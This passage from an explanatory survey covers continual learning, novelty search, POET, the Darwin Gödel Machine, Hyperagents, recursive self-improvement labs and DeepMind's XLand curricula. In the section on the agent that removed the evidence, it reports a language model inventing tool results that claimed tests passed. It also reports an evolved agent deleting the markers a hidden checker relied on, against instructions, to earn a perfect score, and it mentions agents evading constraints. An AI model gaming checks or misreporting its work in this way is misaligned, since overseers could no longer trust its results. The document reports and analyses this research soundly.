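In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. After each addition, the team compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 kinds it became a handicap. By the end, the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

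The third experiment used a simulated ant-shaped robot with eight joints. It learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when friction stayed constant, the ant's changing behaviour kept changing the data it learned from. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

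Inside the failing networks, many of the units (the small elements that compute features) had stopped responding or become near copies of one another. A network starts with random weights, which make its units diverse, and ordinary training gradually uses up that diversity. *Continual backpropagation* restores it by occasionally replacing the least useful unit. The algorithm scores each unit with a running average:

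u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total strength of its outgoing connections. A replacement unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the rest of the network. Its score also starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it until it has had time to become useful. Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and replaced about one every 200 updates.

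With this change, the networks kept their ability to learn in all three experiments. In the second, the continual learner no longer fell behind the fresh network. But L2 regularization, a common technique that keeps weights small, also prevented much of the damage. With it, the ImageNet network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. For the ant, Dohare and colleagues report continual backpropagation only with a little L2 regularization, because without it the results depended too much on the exact settings. Their statement that deep learning "does not work" for continual learning is therefore too broad if it includes networks that use L2 regularization.

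The experiments also leave forgetting largely untested. The ImageNet network never returned to an old pair, and the network with 100 kinds of object kept training on the old ones. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with individual step sizes and a steady supply of new units. Dohare and colleagues' results support adding new units as a remedy for lost plasticity, but they don't show that the two methods together prevent forgetting.

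### Later tests of the remedy

Later work has raised doubts about how much loss of plasticity matters outside these experiments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on sudden changes of task, and reports that blending one task into the next greatly reduces the problem. This is a reasonable criticism of the ImageNet series, where cats and houses could give way to stop signs and school buses without warning. It applies less well to the ant experiment in which performance collapsed even though the floor didn't change.

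*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on simulated bodies whose environments kept changing. Adding it to TD3, a standard algorithm, generally did not improve performance. The paper suggests that the main difficulty in those tasks was stability, or keeping what the agent had already learned. If so, making the network more plastic would not have addressed the main difficulty.

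Researchers are also adapting the method for robots. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) examines agents that learn from each observation as it arrives. Its networks use units whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A unit stuck near either limit can barely change, but the original formula would rate it as useful because its output is large in magnitude. The paper therefore uses a score that favours units with more room to change.

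### The unsolved parts of OaK

Sutton says the second step of the Alberta Plan, in which a deep network learns continually and finds its own features, is almost the most important because it makes the others possible. Continual backpropagation is a start, but it proposes new features at random. An agent with limited memory needs better guesses. It also needs a way to decide how long to try a feature before giving up on it, because a feature such as "the milk is about to run out" might prove useful only after a week.

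Perception is also unsolved. In the grid experiments, the agent received its exact square as input, while a robot must infer its situation from past observations. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski describe perception as perhaps the least understood part of their basic agent. They also lack a general method for choosing which situations to consider while planning. The grid planner picked squares at random, which would not work in a house.

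Sutton and colleagues ran their stages one after another, so each could rely on the one before it, but in OaK all the stages run at once. Changing a feature changes its subtask, which changes the option and makes the model out of date while the planner is still using it. Sutton told Sequoia that his greatest ambition is a mind that stays coherent under such constant change. The method for judging usefulness must also work under these conditions, because a good feature may look useless until its option and model have been updated.

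In the same interview, Sutton goes too far when he says the field has no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero learned models of board games and video games and used them to search for good moves. Javed immediately narrows the claim, saying that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. That ability is much closer to what OaK is meant to add.

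### Horde, the Critterbot and a physical Atari

The programme's best-known robot experiments tested prediction, which OaK needs for its models. In 2011, Sutton and his colleagues described Horde, a system in which thousands of small learners could share one robot's experience. Each learns a *general value function*, which can predict the future total of any signal, just as an ordinary value function predicts future reward. One might predict how much light will reach a sensor over the next few seconds, and another how long the robot would take to stop if it braked now. Some also learn behaviours, such as how to turn towards a light, while the robot is doing something else.

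They used the Critterbot, a small wheeled robot with many sensors. In a 2014 follow-up paper, Modayil, White and Sutton had a robot learn about 6,000 predictions at once, over periods from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. An ordinary laptop updated them all ten times a second, and many became fairly accurate within half an hour. This showed that real-time learning from one robot's experience was practical on modest hardware. But people had designed the features and chosen what to predict, and most of the predictions covered only the next few seconds, so the robot was still far from planning a longer task such as tidying a room.

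Keen Technologies, founded by the game programmer John Carmack, later built a robot that plays a physical Atari console. Sutton and Javed both worked at Keen. The robot sees the screen through a camera and moves the joystick with motors. AI researchers have used Atari games as a test for years, but usually in software that reports the score directly and pauses while the agent computes. The physical console does neither, so the robot has to read the score from the screen, cope with delays between seeing and acting, and keep learning while the game continues. The games are still simple worlds with a clear reward, so the robot tests real-time learning more than general ability.

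### Two bets on experience

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". Most language systems had learned from human data and worked in short episodes, carrying little over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton wanted agents that learn from one long stream of experience and pursue goals over months or years. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, could take its reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust to the person's wishes over time. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

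Each of them now has a company based on this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton praised Keen but wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient". *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026) reports that Javed announced a funding round of undisclosed size in November.

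Silver is relying on simulators and large amounts of computing power. This worked for AlphaZero, which used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games. Oak Lab's agents, by contrast, are meant to learn in real time, without storing or replaying past data. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

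Javed objects to simulators because people have to build them. If a simulated kitchen gets the friction of wet plates wrong, engineers must notice and correct it. An agent that learns its own model can correct the mistake itself, so Javed wants agents to practise in simulators they have made themselves. Sutton adds that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. But simulators are faster and safer. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need 58 days nonstop to match the 50 million steps of the simulated ant, and it would fall many times. The interviewers also pointed out that some self-driving cars had trained mainly in simulation and then worked on real roads. Simulators therefore seem preferable to real-time learning when people can model the task well, but not otherwise.

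The 20-watt target is speculative. Javed admits that just storing a trillion numbers would probably use more power than that today. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, a task that takes 2,000 watts now will take 20 in ten years. That arithmetic is correct, but Javed estimated five to ten years, and after five the task would still take about 200 watts. Sutton's reasoning also depends on the agent already being able to run on 2,000 watts, which nobody has demonstrated.

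### No rival to language models yet

An obvious objection is that no agent built on these principles can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model. Language models write software and prove theorems, while the fullest published test of OaK's stages took place in a grid with four rooms. Sutton himself argues that researchers should favour the methods that make the best use of growing computing power, and so far language models have done this far more successfully.

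Javed replies that results will almost certainly get worse before they get better. A new method has to compete with one that thousands of people have refined, and large companies can't risk selling a worse product while they explore. His reply is plausible, since neural networks were also unimpressive for decades. Sutton regards language as only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence and thinks models that stop learning on release will eventually reach a limit.

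However, defenders of almost any unsuccessful programme could say the same. To answer the objection, Oak Lab needs results at an intermediate scale, though it doesn't need to match a language model. The most useful result would be an agent that runs all of OaK's stages together, finds its own subgoals in an unfamiliar world, and improves with more computing power.

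## Evolutionary search without a fixed goal, from POET to self-rewriting agents

An OaK agent would find its own subgoals, but people would still choose the reward those subgoals serve. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune suspect that pursuing a distant goal directly can make it harder to reach, and they have built a research programme on that idea. Their model is evolution, which produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Many of our ancestors looked nothing like people, so a breeder who selected worms for their resemblance to humans would probably have discarded the ones that humans descended from. The three researchers want algorithms that keep many different results and build on whichever turn out to be useful.

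### A maze that misleads

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has to breed a controller that steers a robot out of a maze. It starts with random controllers, scores each by how close to the exit its robot ends up, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. If the maze has a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall, robots that enter the dead end score well. The real way out first leads away from the exit, so robots that start along it score badly and the algorithm discards their controllers. Researchers call such a score *deceptive*.

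In *novelty search*, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, did without the score. Their algorithm favours robots whose behaviour differs from what it has seen before. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it ends up, and its novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points of other robots, past and present. If k is 3 and those points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. A robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 11 and is more likely to have offspring, even if it has moved away from the exit. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, stopping there is no longer new, and the search moves on.

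Novelty search clearly outperformed search for the objective, both in mazes and in training a two-legged robot to walk. In the harder mazes, search for the objective almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always found the exit.

These results depend on a good choice of behaviour to measure. The walls of a maze leave a robot few places to stop, and the exit is one of them. In an open field, a robot could keep scoring well by wandering further and further away. The experiments therefore show that a goal can mislead a search, but not that a search without one will usually find something useful.

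### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* algorithms select for performance again, but only among candidates that behave similarly. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid. For walking robots, one axis might be how high they lift their feet and the other how much they lean. Each cell keeps the best robot found so far for that combination, so a slow, high-stepping walker survives even if a low-stepping one is twice as fast. The archive is a collection of *stepping stones*, intermediate solutions that may lead to unexpected ones.

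The Innovation Engine, a related system, evolves pictures that an image-recognition network will classify with confidence. It keeps the best picture for each class and tests every new variant in all the classes. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* how the ancestors of a picture of a recognisable object often belonged to seemingly unrelated classes. They call a move from one class to another *goal switching*.

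The problems in these systems never change, so once a search has filled every cell of its grid, it can only improve the solutions already there. To keep producing new problems, an algorithm called minimal criterion coevolution evolved mazes as well as maze-solvers. A maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it, and a solver could reproduce if it got through at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but the algorithm didn't reward solvers for improving on a maze they had already solved. It also rejected any maze that no current solver could get through, even if one could have learned to with a little practice.

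### How POET works

POET makes up for both weaknesses. It runs in a two-dimensional simulation where a two-legged walker crosses an obstacle course. A small neural network controls each walker through four motorised joints. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

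POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and every later course also has its own walker. It then repeats three operations, performing the first and third only at intervals.

POET begins by creating new courses. Five kinds of number describe a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and its roughness. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of the numbers, for example by making the gaps 0.4 units wider or narrower. It produces up to 512 candidates this way. It then tries a walker on each candidate and rejects those where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has, keeps up to 20 active at once, and retires the oldest to make room.

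Next, POET trains each walker on its own course. It makes 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network, scores them all, and moves the network's parameters θ towards the alterations that did well:

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the i-th random alteration, σ sets its size, E is the score of the altered walker, n is the number of copies, and α sets how far the parameters move.

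Finally, POET tries to transfer walkers between courses. For each course, it tests the walkers from the other courses, both as they are and after a little training on that course, and replaces the course's current walker if one of them does better.

One transfer shows how a skill learned on a harder course can improve a walker's performance on an easier one. On a level course, a walker had learned to shuffle along with one knee on the ground. POET created a version of the course with small stumps and moved a copy of the walker there at iteration 400. The copy kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the level course, where it replaced the shuffler and went on to score 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the shuffler alone for 3,000 iterations, it scored only 309 and never stood up.

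### POET against direct training

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same training method. Each course had five runs of up to 16,000 steps each. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because a walker that stops with 20 points keeps them, while one that tries to jump and falls ends up with −80. The score was deceptive, like the distance to the exit in the maze.

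Wang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between POET and a curriculum. The curriculum started a walker on level ground and made the course a little harder, moving it towards the target course, each time the walker scored 200. They classed a target course as "challenging" if it met one of three conditions (high stumps, wide gaps or very rough ground), "very challenging" if it met two, and "extremely challenging" if it met all three. The curriculum often reached the challenging courses but fell well short of the others.

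This comparison favours POET in two ways. The researchers chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET cannot be directed towards a target chosen beforehand. They also gave the curriculum only as many training steps as POET had spent on the direct ancestors of each target. A whole POET run trained up to 20 walkers at a time and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Much of that work went into branches that might have helped but didn't.

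The best evidence for POET's design comes from a test that did not require choosing targets. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, and none of those runs solved any extremely challenging courses, while all three ordinary runs did. Each ordinary run made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and about half of them succeeded.

POET's landscapes were still limited to five types of parameter, each with a maximum value. *Enhanced POET* (2020) reports that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. The new version used a neural network to generate the terrain, which allowed far more varied landscapes, but the task was still to walk from left to right.

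### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

POET supplies one part of a larger plan. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will later work out how to combine them. Hyperon is an unusually direct attempt at that last step. On the other route, researchers build an *AI-generating algorithm*, which learns how to produce general AI. It has three parts:

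- a search for the architecture of the learner, such as how to connect its network;
- a search for the learning rule, which would replace hand-written methods such as the formula POET uses to train its walkers;
- the automatic creation of environments to learn in, as POET does with its courses.

Like Sutton, Clune argues that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones, and he expects the design of AI itself to follow the same pattern. Evolution on Earth shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence. Clune thinks that learning the design of AI and designing it by hand both deserve research, and he does not claim that learning it must be faster.

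The plan could also require an enormous amount of computation. Evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, and POET needed ten days just to produce walkers for a two-dimensional world. An AI-generating algorithm would have to be vastly more efficient than evolution, but Clune's three parts multiply the computation needed, because testing one learning rule means training a learner with it in many environments. Language models have since offered a shortcut.

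### Language models as judges and as mutation

A system that rewards novelty can fill its archive with trivial differences. A formula counts stumps of height 2.4 and 2.6 as different challenges, and does the same for collecting nine stones and collecting ten. Stanley, Lehman and Clune had long wanted a measure of what is *interesting*, but nobody could write one down. OMNI, which they developed with Jenny Zhang, uses a language model instead. The model receives a list of tasks the agent can already do and picks which others would be worthwhile next. The agent then practises the chosen tasks on which it is making progress. In a later version, OMNI-EPIC, the language model also writes the code for new environments and their rewards.

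This works because people have written so much about what they find interesting. But a judge trained on human writing may miss the value of something nobody has written about.

Language models also changed how evolutionary search mutates programs. A random edit to a program usually breaks it. In Evolution through Large Models, another project led by Lehman, a model trained on code instead proposes edits that resemble changes a programmer might make. The project used this method to evolve programs that describe simulated walking robots. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that in all these systems the agent never rewrites the mechanism that improves it. The idea of an agent doing so is older and came from a different tradition.

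### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on self-improving programs since his 1987 diploma thesis. His best-known design, the *Gödel machine* of 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, any known properties of its environment, and the reward it should maximise. It searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing the search, and it makes the change when it finds one.

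*Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's paper on the design, proves that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal, because the proof already accounts for the option of waiting for something better. Kurt Gödel's work in logic implies a limit to this guarantee. Some rewrites would be beneficial but cannot be proved so within the system, and the machine will never make them.

The more serious problem in practice is that the machine would almost never change. Before replacing its route planner, for example, a household robot would have to prove that the new one will work better in a house with children, pets and wet floors, and nobody knows how to prove that.

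Schmidhuber had also tried a less demanding rule in the 1990s. His programs modified their own way of learning and kept only modifications followed by a lasting rise in reward per unit of time (Schmidhuber, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*). Testing a change instead of proving its value was thus an established idea by 2025, but a good source of changes had been missing.

### Test after change: the Darwin Gödel Machine

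In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Clune as one of the two senior researchers, combined a language model with an archive in the style of quality-diversity. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to repair or extend other software. Since the agents are themselves software, they can work on their own code, and agents that become better at programming should also become better at improving themselves.

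The language model inside never changes. Evolution acts on the program around it, which determines the model's instructions, its tools, and what happens to its answers. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. If the parent solves a share a of its test tasks and has n working offspring, its weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).
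2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The weights give weak agents a chance of being chosen as parents. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring has a weight of 0.10. One that solves only a fifth but has no offspring has a weight of 0.047, so the system picks it almost half as often. Zhang and colleagues present the system as a search for interesting new agents, but the archive contains no measure of how novel or interesting an agent is. The archive's diversity comes only from keeping almost every agent and favouring parents with few offspring.

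After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. One agent learned to replace specific text in a file without rewriting the whole thing. Others made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

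Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A search that always built on its best agent would have missed this lineage, as the comparison with three reduced versions also suggests.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (test subset) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
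| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive contributed most to the gains, since without it the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Self-improvement in the strict sense contributed less. When the unimproved first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that agents got better at modifying agents, as is the higher share of new agents that could still edit code (51% in the full system, 33% without self-improvement). But the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 in model fees, and each version with a component removed cost about $10,000, so the extra spending may explain some of the difference.

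Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other models and on other benchmarks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% there, against 19% for the initial agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, and with two other models it gained barely one point on Polyglot itself. So some improvements were general, while others suited one model or one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues also note that stronger models need less elaborate programs around them, which could make some of the DGM's improvements unnecessary.

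### The agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the different goal of evolving agents that prevented the language model from reporting results from tools it had not run. When its records grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run some tests, followed by an invented report that they had all passed.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the program add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, and the researchers hid the code that checked for imitation from it.

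One agent scored 1.67 by filtering out many of the invented calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues discovered this by reading the code, and report that such cheating was more common when agents could see the checker. A strong search can exploit a gap in its measure in this way, but the DGM's main gains look more trustworthy because many of them carried over to other tests.

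### Editing the method of improvement

Later systems changed how the DGM chooses parents and how it modifies them. An agent that programs well does not always produce the best descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by the success of its whole *clade* (the agent and all its descendants). This is close to the original idea of a stepping stone, which is valuable for what it leads to.

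A more fundamental change concerns the second step of the DGM's cycle, the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed improvement. People wrote this procedure, and no agent could alter it. The system also relied on programming being both the task and the means of self-improvement. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not become better at rewriting its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, all of which an agent can edit. They ran it on two unfamiliar tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward formulas to teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The system built tools for its own work, such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped.

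| Version | Paper decisions | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each job | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

These are median scores over five runs on held-out tasks. In the robot test, the agents had practised writing rewards for walking forward and then had to write one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often produced ones that only made it stand tall. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the firmest conclusion is that the system could work without the hand adaptation. The rise from zero on paper decisions also exaggerates the learning, because the first agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format.

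The result most relevant to recursive self-improvement came from a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The part of the agent that makes improvements had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had never worked on mathematics, but it produced much better graders than the original version did. It had apparently learned something general about how to improve an agent. Zhang and colleagues note that they have not shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

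### The self-improvement laboratories of 2026

By 2026, investors were funding this kind of research. Recursive Superintelligence, a company led by Richard Socher, came out of secrecy in May with $650 million in funding, a $4.65 billion valuation, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). It plans to build self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms. In an interview, *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), Socher says that nobody has yet achieved this, and distinguishes it from asking an AI to improve something else, such as a letter or another learning system.

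The company's first results came from tasks such as training models faster and using hardware more efficiently. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, its own account, says the company chose these tasks partly because they have clear measures that it could protect against cheating. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means starting with problems where people already know what counts as better.

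Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped to develop the DGM, opened its own self-improvement laboratory in June. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out a plan to achieve self-improvement with modest computing power by reducing the number of attempts needed. One of its earlier systems, ShinkaEvolve, solved an optimisation problem with 150 samples. The company has also reported self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. In September, Schmidhuber, who invented the DGM's predecessor, the Gödel machine, became its chief scientific adviser. Sakana AI (2026) has since announced that it will train its own language models from scratch. That could eventually let agents change the model itself, which the DGM never did.

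Larger companies have a looser kind of self-improvement, in which AI helps people build the next AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic did not allow the most useful evidence to be published. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is in such cases. At Anthropic it would have to include the staff, while in the DGM it is only the program wrapped around a fixed model.

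### Open-ended inside a narrow frame

One objection is that people still set the tasks and scores in all these systems, so the search is free only within limits they set. What each system could and could not change largely supports this objection.

| System | What the search can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | The robot's controller | The maze and the measure of behaviour |
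| POET | The courses and the walkers' controllers | The kinds of obstacle, the walker's body and the score |
| DGM | The agent's code | The language model, the tasks, the score and the rules of the archive |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including how it makes improvements | The language model, the tasks, the score and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

The DGM has a built-in limit, because an agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent. Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness as requiring an endless supply of new goals, and by that standard POET comes closer than the more recent and more capable systems.

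The DGM's agents are written in Python, which can express any computation, so in principle they could become any program. But the DGM keeps agents based on their scores on a test of programming skill, and a discovery that doesn't help with programming doesn't raise the score. Defenders can answer that every search has limits, and that evolution produced both bacteria and people within fixed laws of physics. Evolution had no such fixed test, though. Each new species changed the conditions for others, as when trees created an opening for animals that could climb.

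Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing this by letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. That would combine POET's evolving tasks with the DGM's self-rewriting agents, and OMNI-EPIC has shown one way to generate the tasks. This may not be enough to sustain novelty. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested evolutionary search on ideas for AI experiments, an open-ended subject by most standards, and found that it worked well at first but gained only a limited amount from scaling up.

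Zhang and colleagues could catch the agent that removed its markers because they had fixed the purpose of the test and could compare the agent's behaviour with it. If a system that invents its own tasks and scores made the same kind of change, an observer would find it much harder to tell whether it had cheated or found a new goal.

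## Agents trained across generated worlds

POET's walkers can only cross obstacles. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, have tried to train a single agent with much broader abilities, using software that supplies an endless variety of tasks. They hope that enough varied practice will prepare the agent for tasks it has never seen. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the software also needs a way to choose useful ones.

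### Choosing tasks by regret

Researchers call the automatic choice of training tasks *unsupervised environment design*. People write a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the layout of a room, and a program changes the settings as the agent learns. Many such programs look for tasks with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible average score on a task and the agent's own:

regret(m) = V(π*, m) − V(π, m).

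Here m is the task, π is the agent's policy, π* is the best policy for that task, and V is the average score. Suppose a simulated household robot has three tasks available:

| Task | Best possible score | Robot's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a cup from an empty table | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Take a cup from a crowded sink | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Take a cup from a locked cupboard, with no key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

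Using regret, the program chooses the sink, because the robot does badly there and could do much better. If it chose the task with the lowest score, the robot would spend its time on a cupboard that nobody could open, and if it chose the highest, the robot would practise at the empty table, where it has one point left to gain. Once practice has raised the robot's score at the sink to 7.5, the regret is only 0.5 and the program moves on. With a large supply of tasks, a curriculum from easy to hard can emerge without anyone ranking them.

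In theory, training on regret also makes an agent robust. Suppose one program keeps finding the task with the most regret while the agent keeps learning to reduce it. If the two reach an equilibrium, no other agent could have a smaller worst-case regret. But nothing guarantees that they will reach one when the agent is a large neural network.

In practice, nobody knows the best possible scores, so *Prioritised level replay* estimates regret, often from the agent's prediction errors. If the robot predicts 2 points at the sink and a lucky attempt earns 6, the error of 4 suggests that it has more to learn there. At the locked cupboard, it predicts 0 points and earns 0, so the error is 0.

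*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes how the method uses these estimates. The agent trains only on an archive that holds a fixed number of tasks. From time to time, the program draws a new task, tests the agent on it without training, and replaces the archived task with the lowest estimate if the new task's estimate is higher. The threshold for entering the archive therefore changes as the agent learns, unlike the two fixed cut-offs POET used to screen its courses.

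Prediction error can be a poor estimate of regret. Suppose a game awards either 10 points or none on a coin toss, whatever the robot does. The best forecast is 5, and every result is 5 points away from it. That error would keep the game in the archive even though its true regret is zero.

Choosing training levels is harder when the agent has opponents, because a maze that is easy against one player can be hard against another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that keeps a population of opponents and stores high-regret levels for each one. In laser tag and car racing, choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately could miss the pairing with the most regret. As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and the racetracks gained more sharp turns.

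Regret can also show where a fully trained agent is weak. Samvelyan divided a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and searched each for situations in which TiZero, a football program, did much worse than a reference player. The search found various weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's largest experiment with this kind of curriculum took place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of uneven floors and coloured objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, where each task combines a game, a world to play it in and any other players. The Adaptive Agents Team then added rules that work like simple chemistry. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear.

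The simulator can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Combining the wrong objects may destroy one it needs. The system can express more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. For the main single-player experiment, the team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks.

AdA, the agent trained on this pool, gets several attempts, or *trials*, at each task. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and AdA keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. During training, AdA had up to six trials per task, and reinforcement learning favoured policies that explored in early trials and used what they found in later ones. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and AdA adapts to a new task only through its memory of earlier trials. Researchers call this *meta-learning* because a slow learning process produces a faster one.

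The repeated trials also change which tasks are worth practising. Suppose a prize worth 10 points is in one of two identical boxes. On the first trial the agent can only guess, so it averages 5 points however much it trains. On the second it can remember which box holds the prize and score 10. The team therefore estimated regret from the last trial alone, which keeps the curriculum from overusing tasks whose only difficulty is an unavoidable first guess.

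On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA improved with extra trials in more than 80% of cases. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and human players. Both improved from trial to trial, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and AdA beat them on some tasks, probably because those tasks required awkward control. AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which one object had to be used as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

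The comparison covers only how fast AdA adapts after training. Its main single-player training run lasted 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. People have far less practice at games like these, but they have experience of a much more varied world.

Agents trained on a curriculum of high-regret tasks did much better than agents trained on tasks drawn at random, and the tasks in the archive grew more complex as the agents improved. Networks that could retrieve stored moments adapted successfully, but a standard recurrent network, which must compress its whole past into one summary, did not. The team ran each comparison only once, after finding that results varied little between runs.

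### Why 25 billion tasks were not enough

AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month, even though most of its task pool was unused. The shortest trial takes 75 steps, so in 100 billion steps AdA could have trained on at most 1.3 billion tasks, or about 5% of the pool. The rest would mostly have been new arrangements of familiar things.

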